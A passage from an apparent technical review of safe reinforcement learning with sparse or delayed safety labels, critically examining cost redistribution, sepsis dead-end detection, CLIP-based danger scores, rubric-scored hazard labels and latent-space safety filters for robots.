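RLSF and TraCeS both collect new labels as the policy changes, but *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed set of recordings and nobody to ask for more labels. A monitor stopped each unsafe episode at the first violation, so the recording ends there with a label of 1. Safe episodes are labeled 0.

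Their method trains a network to predict a trajectory's label from what has happened up to a given step. The cost of a step is the amount by which it changes the prediction:

cost of step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

The last step also receives a correction, equal to the true label minus the final prediction. Here is an invented trip with only four steps:

| Step | Prediction | Cost assigned |
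|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the depot | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It crosses the corridor | 0.1 | 0 |
| It turns towards a bus queue | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| It speeds up and the monitor stops it | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 correction |

The costs add up to 1, the original label. If the robot had turned away at the last step, lowering the prediction to 0.2, and finished safely, that step would have had a cost of −0.3 and a correction of −0.2, bringing the trajectory's total to 0. Unlike TraCeS, this method can give an action credit for reducing danger.

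Gelo and colleagues prove that the redistribution changes neither the set of policies that meet the budget nor the best policy among them, because the costs of every trajectory still add up to its label. The proof holds however bad the predictions are, since the correction offsets any error in the total. A bad predictor only assigns the costs to unhelpful points in the trajectory.

The equivalence is exact only without discounting. The proof adds up undiscounted costs, but the paper defines total cost with a discount factor below 1, and its training algorithm discounts too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 100 counts as 0.37. If the method moves the whole cost to step 50, it counts as 0.61, so a policy with that cost would meet a budget of 0.5 before the redistribution and exceed it afterwards.

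The redistributed costs are also equivalent only to the labels, so if the monitor leaves out cyclists, the costs do too. The correction also needs a label for each trajectory, which exists for the recordings but not for the trajectories the new policy will produce.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle was a violation, and on a robot arm that had to avoid a spherical zone. Each task had 5,000 recorded episodes. They compared redistribution with leaving the whole cost on the last step, and with a classifier that estimates how likely a step is to belong to an unsafe trajectory or to end one. Redistribution reduced violation rates roughly fivefold across the two tasks.

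On the highway, its return did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained without a constraint (p = 0.35), but with only a handful of runs, a moderate loss could easily go undetected. For each method, the researchers tried several budgets and evaluated the policy with the fewest violations, so typical runs were probably less safe. With the tightest budget, the highway policy kept a large distance from other vehicles and then left the road.

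### Stop labels in the wrong place

Gelo and colleagues also corrupted the highway labels, keeping the budget they had chosen using clean labels. In one test, they randomly moved each stop label up to 15 steps earlier or later. In the other, they flipped the labels of 20% of trajectories, deleting the stop label from unsafe ones and adding one at a random step in safe ones. In both tests, violation rates changed less with redistribution than with the other two methods, and returns stayed stable. Each result comes from three runs.

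The method's design explains the first result. The predictor learns from the trajectory's total, which is still 1 after the label moves, whereas a method that leaves the cost on the labelled step penalises the wrong step. The test does not represent a slow supervisor, though, because its shifts go both ways and average zero, while human reaction time always makes labels late.

The flipped labels are harder to interpret, because they make a constrained learner more cautious. A trajectory has only one label here, so the earlier budget formula applies with T = 1 and both error rates equal to 0.2:

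limit on the true share of unsafe trips = (d − 0.2) / 0.6

A budget of 0.3 thus becomes a limit of 0.17, and for any budget below 0.5 the limit is stricter than intended. No policy would meet a budget below 0.2. A low violation rate under this noise could therefore come from the tighter limit or from good credit assignment. Flipping labels only from unsafe to safe would be a harder test, because it would loosen the limit.

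### Keeping or discarding whole trajectories

Finding the steps that made a trajectory unsafe may not be necessary. *Certified Safety Curation* ranks recorded trajectories by how safe they appear, keeps the highest-ranked and trains a policy to copy them. In one of its comparisons, the ranking came from a classifier trained on 200 labels, each marking a trajectory as within or over the cost budget. The resulting policies met the budget on 11 of 15 simulated tasks. Policies trained to copy every trajectory that was truly within budget met it on 12, but that method requires a label for each trajectory.

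Training on exact costs for single steps worked less well. When the researchers gave more weight to recorded actions with lower true costs, the policies for two simulated runners reached costs of 235 and 169, against a budget of 20. Their explanation is that avoiding a hazard takes a series of actions, and reweighting individual actions breaks up the series. On one navigation task, however, 5 of 11 step-level variants met the budget. These policies also learned by copying recordings, whereas PPO-Lagrangian tries out new behaviour and learns from the consequences, so it may make better use of costs for single steps.

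A safe selection of trajectories does not guarantee a safe policy either. In the paper's full method, which adds comparisons between short clips, one simulated swimmer learned from a selection in which only 14.5% of trajectories were over budget, but its own cost averaged 58.9 against a budget of 20.

### Dead ends in hospital records

In medicine, the only label is often a late one. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) used the intensive-care records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. The records show how each stay ended but don't mark which treatments were dangerous.

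The researchers define a *dead end* as a state from which death is certain whatever the doctors do next. They train two value functions to find these states. The first is trained with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and the second with a reward of +1 for recovery. Rewards are not discounted, so a death three days later counts as much as one in the next hour.

Learning carries the final outcome back one step at a time. The value of a treatment is the average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of each state is that of the best treatment available there. Suppose a treatment leads with probability 0.3 to a state where death is certain, and otherwise to one where the best care leaves a 10% risk. Its value in the first function is

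−(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = −0.37

Reversing the sign of the value gives the lowest risk of death still achievable after that treatment. A dead end has a value of exactly −1. A state that many dying patients passed through gets a good value if some treatment there leads to recovery, whereas RLSF would label it unsafe because it shares a trajectory with a death.

From this, Fatemi and colleagues derive a rule for any treatment policy:

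probability of choosing a treatment ≤ 1 + its value

A treatment with a value of −0.8 should be chosen at most 20% of the time. In a small maze with known dead ends, the learned values reached −1 almost only where they should have.

The values are less reliable with hospital data, so the researchers used thresholds. They judged a patient's state by the median of each value over the 25 possible combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and raised a red flag when the first median was below −0.25 and the second below 0.75. A red flag therefore means that the estimated risk of death is above 25%, which is far from certain.

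In records held back from training, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients 24 hours before they died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. At 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of the dying patients as being in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If the 48-hour rates applied to all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test records, the method would flag about eight patients correctly and five wrongly.

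Fatemi and colleagues also aligned 151 patients by the time of their first flag. The estimated values fell sharply four to eight hours before the flag, and doctors gave much more fluid and medication at about the same time. The treatments they chose had lower estimated values than the five best of the 25 options. The researchers take this as a sign that better treatments were available.

### What outcomes in records cannot establish

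The records alone can't support that conclusion, because doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the extreme case, in which a naive learner concludes that any drug may cause death because healthy people don't receive it. Fatemi and colleagues point out that survivors and non-survivors had similar severity scores and estimated values before the flag, but a doctor at the bedside may have noticed something that neither measure reflects. A policy learned from such data could also endanger patients by recommending too little treatment, a risk that *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) warns about.

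The outcome label is also flawed. "Death" here means the last record of a patient whose death was imminent, including patients who asked to stop treatment and those whose life support doctors had disconnected. If doctors withdraw care because they consider a case hopeless, the recorded death appears to confirm their judgement, whether or not it was right. A learner would then identify the patient's condition as a dead end, even though the death may have resulted only from the decision to withdraw care.

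The researchers did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review the flagged treatments. They present it as a warning for doctors to consider and say it should not be the only basis for withholding treatment.

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) revised the method to predict a range of outcomes for each treatment and judge the treatment by the average of the worst ones. It also added a penalty that lowers the value of treatments with little data. On records of 6,188 patients, the new version gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average than the original. It ranked a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor 79% of the time, compared with 66% for the original (AUCs of 0.79 and 0.66).

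Adding only the penalty to the old method raised the AUC to 0.77, so predicting the range of outcomes added little more. Part of the earlier warning also comes from the design, because the average of the worst outcomes is always at least as bad as the overall average and so crosses a given threshold sooner. The flags came earlier for survivors too. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments.

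The length of a time step also affects which treatment is blamed. Fatemi and colleagues averaged each measurement over four hours. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a doctor responds with a drug within the same four hours, the data no longer show which came first. Killian and colleagues used one-hour steps, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated trial, found that forcing irregular treatment times into a fixed schedule can produce policies that perform badly when decisions are made at other times. The usual retrospective evaluation does not reveal this problem if its data follow the same schedule.

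## Vision-language models as hazard detectors

Delayed labels leave the learner to work out which step was dangerous. A detector that judges danger from a single camera image could label every step, including those before an accident. *Vision-language models*, neural networks that learn from images and text together, seem well suited to this because the designer can describe the danger in words instead of programming a cost rule or labeling examples. In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming claimed that such a model can detect a collision before it happens. Their tests in September and October contradict this and suggest that the model's score mostly measured something other than danger.

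### From an image to a danger score

Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that converts an image or a sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. CLIP learned from captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it lies between −1 and 1. They kept CLIP *frozen*, meaning its weights did not change while the agent learned.

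For the FormulaOne racing task, they wrote four safe captions, such as "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely", and four danger captions, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". For each image, a program averages the similarity to the safe captions (s₊) and to the danger captions (s₋), then subtracts:

margin = s₊ − s₋

It also turns the margin into a confidence score:

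κ = |2σ(100 × margin) − 1|

where σ is again the logistic function. If s₊ is 0.275 and s₋ is 0.250, which are typical values for this task, the margin is 0.025 and κ is 0.85.

The confidence score depends only on how far the margin is from zero, so an image that clearly matched the danger captions would also score high. Such images were rare. In September, Tetteh and Fleming sampled 2,400 images from driving videos, and all were closer to the safe captions than to the danger captions.

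### Where the score enters training

A designer can add the score to the reward, to the cost or to the rule that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming's method adds a bonus to the reward at every step:

bonus = 0.1 × κ × (s₊ + 1) / 2

In the example, the bonus is about 0.054 per step, or 54 over an episode of 1,000 steps.

The method leaves the simulator's cost unchanged. Adding the danger score to it would be risky because the score is always high. The score, rescaled to (s₋ + 1) / 2, averaged 0.626 in one set of FormulaOne episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.0065. Even with a weight of 0.04, it would add about 25 to the cost of a 1,000-step episode and use up the whole budget, regardless of how the car drove.

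Instead, the danger score goes into the multiplier's update. The usual rule compares the mean cost with the budget d. The modified rule uses

(mean cost − d) + 0.01 × (mean danger score − 0.5)

With a mean cost of 40, a budget of 25 and a mean danger score of 0.624, this is 15 + 0.00124. The extra term is too small to matter. It never exceeded 0.005 across 8,572 training rounds, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2.

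A larger weight would not make the multiplier respond to early warnings, because averaging discards the order of events. Suppose a perfect detector outputs 1 on the 20 steps before every collision and 0 otherwise. Its average output over a round of 20,000 steps with ten collisions is 0.01. A useless detector that outputs 1 on the 20 steps *after* every collision has the same average, so the multiplier moves by the same amount. If every collision counts equally, adding this average only changes the effective budget, as uniform label noise does.

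A bonus or cost at each step preserves the timing, but it can help the agent avoid a collision only if the score changes before the collision. The later tests measured whether it did.

### The claim of early warning

The June paper illustrated its claim with one FormulaOne drive, in which the danger score rose several steps before the simulator recorded a cost. It also reported that the multiplier rose faster when its update included the danger score. In September, Tetteh and Fleming found that the average multipliers with and without the score differed by at most 0.029 over the first 39 rounds, and that the direction of the difference varied between runs. The June paper's main safety result, a lower catastrophe rate on medium-difficulty MetaDrive roads, also disappeared under the revised evaluation.

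The September study then tested whether the scores gave early warning of contact, using 180 FormulaOne episodes from policies trained without CLIP and 180 from policies trained with it. For each step without contact, the researchers recorded whether a contact followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). They then calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a score is higher on a random step that was followed by contact within the window than on a random step that was not. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5.

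The researchers calculated 96 AUCs, for four CLIP scores, six time windows and two groups of policies, with and without adjusting for differences between episodes. All 96 were between 0.149 and 0.497, so no score tended to rise before contact. Counting the steps since the start of the episode gave AUCs of 0.512 to 0.614. If a score's AUC is well below 0.5, a fall in the score could still serve as a warning. With the scores reversed in this way, 66 of the 96 AUCs were higher than the step count's. But the researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum for evidence of early warning, and the reversed confidence score, adjusted for differences between episodes, stayed below that at 20 and 40 steps.

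The June paper cited an AUC of 0.78 on the hardest FormulaOne level as evidence that the confidence score predicts danger. That figure measured how well the score identified contact already in progress, and the September paper adds that the researchers had fitted the score's parameters to the same images. At a threshold that flagged 87% of contact steps, fewer than 13% of the flagged steps involved contact.

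### Fewer catastrophes on one level, more on another

Training with CLIP did improve one result. The table shows catastrophe rates (the share of episodes with a cost above 100) for PPO-Lagrangian with and without the CLIP terms. In Bullet, another simulator, a car drives to a goal among obstacles.

| Task | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
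|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The improvement on Hard has the best support, since nine of the ten paired runs had fewer catastrophes with CLIP, though part of that improvement may come from cars that barely moved. On Easy, results got worse with CLIP in all three pairs, but three pairs are too few for a conventional exact test to reach significance. Harder levels have denser traffic and larger maps, so the results can't show whether CLIP helps more in heavy traffic.

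Changing the captions made little difference to this pattern. With two generic captions, "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", the catastrophe rate was 22.2% on Hard and 26.0% on Easy. More specific captions about other vehicles and lane boundaries gave rates of 20.4% and 23.3%. The confidence score also varied little on Hard, with a median between 0.90 and 0.98 in the sampled videos, so the agent received nearly the full bonus on most steps.

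In June, Tetteh and Fleming suggested that CLIP did not help on Easy because a front-facing camera rarely captures a collision before impact. The September and October papers describe the MetaDrive images as views from above, so that explanation would not apply.

### What changes in the picture before a contact

In October, Tetteh and Fleming used a closer comparison to look for smaller changes in the confidence score. They recorded 180 episodes from three FormulaOne policies that had never received the score, so it could not have influenced the driving. The episodes contained 130 isolated contacts, each following at least 20 steps without contact. The researchers compared the score before each contact with the score at a contact-free moment in the same episode.

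The score dropped by about 0.16 roughly 20 steps, or 0.8 seconds, before a contact and stayed about that much lower until impact. The distance to the barrier could have explained this drop, so a second comparison used moments when the nearest hazard was at a similar distance and direction, with a similar time to impact. The drop was then 0.13 to 0.15, so the score does contain some information about upcoming contact. A drop is also consistent with the AUCs below 0.5 in September.

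One explanation is that CLIP detects the approaching barrier. Another is that the score measures how closely the image matches the scene in the captions, a racing car on a track. A car about to hit something has often already turned away from the track, so the image no longer fits the captions well, even if no barrier is in view.

The drop was 1.37 within-episode standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and 0.34 when it was near, and the 95% interval for the near group included zero. If CLIP detected barriers, the drop should have been largest near them. The drop was 1.80 when there was no hazard within 45 degrees of straight ahead, though this figure comes from only eight episodes. The researchers did not test whether the differences between these groups were statistically significant.

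Before contact, the similarity to "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" fell, as did the similarity to the caption about a car centred on the track. If the model captured the difference in meaning, the two similarities should have moved in opposite directions. The similarity to the two captions that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

The researchers then replaced the four safe captions and scored the same images again. The changes are in standard deviations.

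| Captions | Change in similarity before contact | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original safe captions | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Negated, such as "the racecar is not following the track" | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
| Absurd, such as "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated, such as "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

Reversing the meaning of the safe captions barely changed the result, but changing their subject reversed it. This suggests that the score measures resemblance to a racing scene rather than whether the car is driving safely.

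### The part that all the captions share

A caption's embedding contains a part that it shares with the other captions and a part of its own. If t̄ is the average of the eight embeddings, each one is

tᵢ = t̄ + δᵢ

The margin subtracts the average of four captions from the average of the other four, which cancels t̄, the part they all share. Similarity to t̄ alone doesn't distinguish safe from dangerous, yet across nine policies it fell by 0.42 standard deviations before a contact, 73% as much as the margin's drop of 0.58. The 73% compares the sizes of the two drops and is not the shared part's contribution to the margin, since the subtraction removes that part. The difference between safe and danger captions is therefore not the only thing that carries information about upcoming contact.

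The distinction does contribute to the drop. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, the real division had the third-largest drop, and the average across all 70 was only 0.11. Simple measures of the image, such as the number of edges, also changed before contact, and the sample was too small to establish whether the margin did better than these measures.

CLIP also barely separates the two groups of captions. The average similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption is 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. The scores for the two groups therefore tend to rise and fall together, so they differ little.

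### The same moment from another camera

If the score measures how a scene looks, moving the camera should change the score. Tetteh and Fleming ran ten policies in FormulaOne and rendered the same moments from four viewpoints. From the driver's view, the confidence score dropped by 0.45 standard deviations before contact. From a camera following the car and two overhead cameras, the drops were 0.14 or less, too small to distinguish from zero.

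The best viewpoint varied between tasks. In a task where a simple robot drives to goals among hazard zones, only the overhead views showed a clear drop. In another task, with a small car, three of the four views did. The researchers suspected that the flat hazard discs were easier to see from above, but making the discs taller did not clearly increase the advantage of the robot's own view.

The MetaDrive test used the overhead view that CLIP had received in training, and the score did not detectably change at any of 51 moments around 416 contacts. The fall in catastrophes on Hard therefore occurred in the one simulator where the score had shown no sign of a coming collision.

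Labels based on a score like this would be misspecified if a delivery robot's captions all described a robot on a pavement. The score could drop when the robot turned to face a hedge and stay high when a child stepped in front of it on a tidy, well-lit pavement.

### Danger scores that do rise

These results apply to one version of CLIP with one set of captions. The October audit also scored some of the same images with a larger version of CLIP and with Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Qwen2-VL's score is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The shorter caption set contains only "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision".

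| Model | Captions | Change in safe score | Change in danger score | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | Eight | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.85 |
| Large CLIP | Eight | +0.14 | +0.84 | −0.71 |
| Small CLIP | Two | −0.18 | +0.39 | −0.69 |
| Qwen2-VL | Eight | −0.59 | +0.29 | −0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | Two | −0.41 | +0.23 | −0.35 |

The danger score rose in every case except the one used in training. The rise was most reliable with the large CLIP, where it remained clear in all 200 repeats of the analysis with different comparison moments. This model separates the safe captions from the danger captions better, as does the small CLIP when given only two captions. The June claim may therefore hold for a better choice of model or captions. However, the researchers tested negated captions and distant hazards only on the small CLIP, so the large one could also be responding to the scene.

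### Training with a constant confidence score

Even if the confidence score does not detect hazards, training with it reduced catastrophes on MetaDrive Hard. To test whether the reduction depended on the score, Tetteh and Fleming trained two more groups of policies. One group trained with the confidence fixed at 0.850, its average in earlier drives. The other trained with confidence scores recorded in a different episode, which varied realistically but were unrelated to the current image.

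| Confidence score in the bonus | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No CLIP bonus | 10 | 0.281 |
| From the current image | 10 | 0.192 |
| Constant | 15 | 0.176 |
| From the wrong episode | 15 | 0.210 |

The constant reduced the catastrophe rate by 0.106 compared with no bonus (p = 0.036). The rate can therefore fall even when the score doesn't respond to the image, so a lower rate is not evidence that the confidence score detects hazards.

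The rates for the real score and the constant differ by 0.016, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.71). This does not establish that the two are equally good, because 25 runs could easily miss a moderate advantage for either. The size of the constant's benefit is also uncertain, since the design could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.133. No comparison involving scores from the wrong episode was conclusive. The experiment covered one simulator and one learning algorithm.

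The control may also leave some visual information in the bonus. The September formula calculates the bonus by multiplying the confidence by the current image's similarity to the safe captions. If the October runs used the same formula, the bonus still varied with the image after the confidence was fixed.

A nearly constant bonus could also encourage cautious or idle driving. If an episode ends when the car arrives, the agent collects more bonus by taking longer. At 0.05 per step, 400 extra steps add 20 to the return before discounting. If every episode had the same length, a constant bonus would add the same amount to every policy's return, and the best policy would stay the same. An incentive to drive slowly would fit the larger number of inactive episodes on Hard, but it does not explain the increase in catastrophes on Easy, and the experiments did not test for it.

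### Questions about specific hazards

Captions are a crude way to ask about danger. ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's method that learned from graded labels, instead uses a *rubric*, which is a list of specific questions with a description for each level of the answer. It fine-tunes the robot's policy but keeps Qwen3-VL, the model that scores the images, frozen.

For a wheeled robot, the rubric asks how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading for it (4), whether they are touching (5), whether part of it may be out of view (2) and how much room is left to manoeuvre (3). Each answer is a number from 0 for safe to 1 for dangerous. Suppose an image scores 0.6 for closeness, 0.3 for heading, 0.3 for room and 0 for the rest. The severity ρ is then

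5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 = 5.1

out of a possible 19. The method converts severity into a safety margin,

safety margin = −(aρ + b)

where a positive margin means safe. It chooses a and b by fitting the severities to one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. If a is 0.5 and b is −4, a severity below 8 counts as safe.

This fitting labels every image in an unsafe episode "unsafe", including harmless ones. These wrong labels do limited damage because the fit sets only two numbers, but for the same reason the fit cannot correct the model's ranking. If the model rates a harmless corridor as more severe than a near collision, no positive value of *a* will put them in the right order.

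The paper reports that ShieldVLA had a 57% lower cumulative cost on average than SafeVLA, the Lagrangian method for robot models, but the individual results imply a smaller reduction.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA's cost | ShieldVLA's cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding circular obstacles | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Household navigation | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
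| Household fetching | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

These reductions average 47%. The figure of 57% results if the car's cost is zero, as one sentence in the paper states, rather than 1.30, as reported in its results. ShieldVLA's success rate was also higher than SafeVLA's on all five tasks, by an average of 13 percentage points.

### Whether the rubric labels match real hazards

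Lower cost does not make the labels accurate, as the experiment with constant confidence showed. Tayal and Nambi checked some labels directly on the wheeled-robot task, where the simulator records the true distance to every obstacle. They selected 160 situations, favoring dangerous ones, and measured how well the scores identified danger before contact. They compared versions of the scoring model with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also tried adding two questions that a larger model had proposed after comparing wrongly ranked images.

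| Scoring model | AUC with five questions | AUC with seven questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.608 |

With 160 images, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of at least 0.09, so only the best combination was clearly better than chance. When asked five questions about an image, the smaller model gave the same answer to all five. The paper lists the five-question version as the default for this task.

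The quality of the labels had little effect on the policy. Training on the smaller model's scores gave a success rate of 56% and a cost of 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the larger model. Both costs are about half of SafeVLA's. Perhaps the 160 situations were unusually hard and the labels were more accurate on ordinary images, or perhaps other parts of the method account for most of the gain. When the researchers kept the same safety critic but used it as a Lagrangian penalty, success fell to 33% and cost rose to 7.80. A run with shuffled labels would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

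The best evidence for the rubric comes from the car task, where the researchers also trained a policy on the true distance to the obstacles. That policy had a success rate of 38% and a cost of 1.13, compared with 32% and 1.30 for the policy trained on rubric labels. These differences are about as large as those between separate training runs. On this simple task, seen from above, the rubric was a reasonable substitute for the true distance.

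In the household tasks, the researchers knew only whether each episode had been unsafe, so they could not check the labels of individual images. For navigation, the larger model's scores had an AUC of 0.548 against these episode labels. The prompt begins with the statement that the simulator has detected a collision or safety violation, which is false for most images in an ordinary episode. The model is also asked about objects that the robot saw earlier but that are now out of view, although it receives only the current image.

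A score for the current image can warn of a collision only if the danger is already visible. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies on safety costs that a video model predicts for future images, so those costs also depend on how accurate the predictions are.

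## Failure classifiers inside learned world models

A camera image shows that a soft bag has spilled only after its contents have landed on the table. Anyone can label that image correctly, but by then it is too late to prevent the spill. A shield could block the movement that causes the spill, but calculating the risk requires a model of how the bag and its loose contents move, which is very hard to write by hand.

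A *world model* is a network that predicts what a robot's sensors will record next. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn one from recordings. Its encoder compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers, and another part predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. People label recorded images as failed or not, and a small classifier learns from these labels to recognise failure in the latent state. *Reachability analysis*, a method from control theory, then works backwards to find the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. The result is a *latent safety filter*, a shield that runs on a learned model.

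In one test, a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,000 trajectories of random movements, 150 that picked up the bag safely and 150 that spilled the sweets, then labelled the images by hand.

### From labels to a margin

The classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), called the margin, which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

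mean over safe images of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + mean over failed images of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

The constant δ is the minimum distance each score should be from zero. If δ is 0.5, a safe image with a score of 0.2 has a loss of 0.3, a failed image with the same score has a loss of 0.7, and a failed image with a score of −0.6 has no loss.

Since the loss averages failed and safe images separately, each label in the smaller group counts for more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show real failures, and 200 harmless ones show the gripper covering the bag. If people wrongly label three of those 200 as failures, images of the covered bag make up 2.9% of the failed group but only 2.0% of the safe group. A classifier that cannot tell the 200 images apart will then minimise the loss by scoring all of them as failures. Missing real failures has much less effect. If ten of them look alike, the classifier will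 still recognise them even if people label nine of the ten as safe.

### Working backwards from a failure

The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from state z if it acts as safely as possible. It satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. To make the equation solvable by reinforcement learning, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

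V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

If the world model's predictions are random, the equation uses the average of V(z′). The following example uses γ = 0.9.

| State | Margin ℓ | Best possible next state | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets on the table | −1 | The same | −1 |
| Bag tipped, sweets sliding out | +1 | Sweets on the table | 0.1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 |
| Bag jerked up by its closed end | +1 | Bag tipped | 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.62 |
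| Bag lying on the table | +1 | The same | +1 |

People would label the second and third states safe because nothing has spilled yet, but both have negative values, which mark them as unsafe. The discount factor γ limits how long before a spill the value can turn negative. With γ = 0.9, a state seven steps before an unavoidable spill has a value of +0.04 and appears safe. With γ = 0.9999, the value can be negative almost 7,000 steps before the spill.

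When the robot runs, the filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's value is below a threshold, the filter replaces the proposed action with the one that has the highest value. The threshold is usually set a little above zero to allow for errors and delays. It was 0.3 in the Skittles test.

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, the classifier detected failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 attempts, the filter cut the failure rate from 36% to 20%, and the arm completed the task in the other 80%. A filter based on the estimated probability of failure reached a 22% failure rate, but only with a threshold so strict that the arm left 70% of attempts unfinished.

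With the Skittles, a policy that had learned from a sealed bag spilled 11 times in 15 attempts without the filter and 4 times with it, a 63.6% reduction.

The classifier recognises only the failures that people labelled before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply an image of an unwanted outcome while the robot is in use, and the filter then avoids latent states similar to that image. Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold so that the system recognises a chosen share of failures. However, the filter applies this threshold to the learned safety value, which the conformal guarantee does not cover.

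### Hazards the camera cannot show

A correct label is of little use if the robot's sensors do not register the danger. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* with a robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. They took the labels from an infrared camera and trained one filter on colour images alone and another on colour and infrared images.

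The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the one with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17. The colour-only filter often intervened before the wax was too hot, but its replacement action left the pan on the hotplate. In one recorded lift, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Such an error can stop the filter from choosing to lift, because lifting is predicted to be as dangerous as waiting.

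A classifier using only the colour images was right 87% of the time, but most of the images were safe. The average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones was only 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The colour images removed about 22% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80% for infrared.

A filter for a simulated car failed in a stranger way when it had only colour images. The car heats up inside a circular hot region and becomes unsafe above a certain temperature, but the colour image shows burn marks only after the car leaves the region. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive out before the car overheated, but with colour images alone it learned to stay in the region, where the car overheated without visible damage. The colour-only classifier was still right about the current state 89.5% of the time.

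Kim and colleagues partly solved the problem in the wax task by training a world model to reconstruct the infrared image from the colour image, so the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The filter using this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier than the filter with both cameras, and at more variable temperatures.

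In another task, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images clearly showed spilled rice, but they didn't show whether there was rice in the bottle, so they were not enough to predict a spill. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

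The researchers then used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold, aiming to allow at most 12% of spills. The touch model's filter blocked movements with a predicted spill probability above 24%, and the colour-only filter blocked those above 2%. Each filter allowed 14% of spills in 50 new trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where tilting is harmless, the touch model's filter allowed 60% of movements and the colour-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the touch model's, but it gave many more false alarms.

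### When safe and unsafe states look the same

The colour-only filter had to treat full and empty bottles alike because its camera could not distinguish them. The same problem can arise when the camera shows the difference but the encoder discards it. A world model learns to predict its own next latent state, and it may do that well without keeping the details that matter for safety.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, published a way to measure this in November 2026. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe and unsafe transitions in each. The *overlap* is

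safe transitions in cells that also contain an unsafe one / all safe transitions

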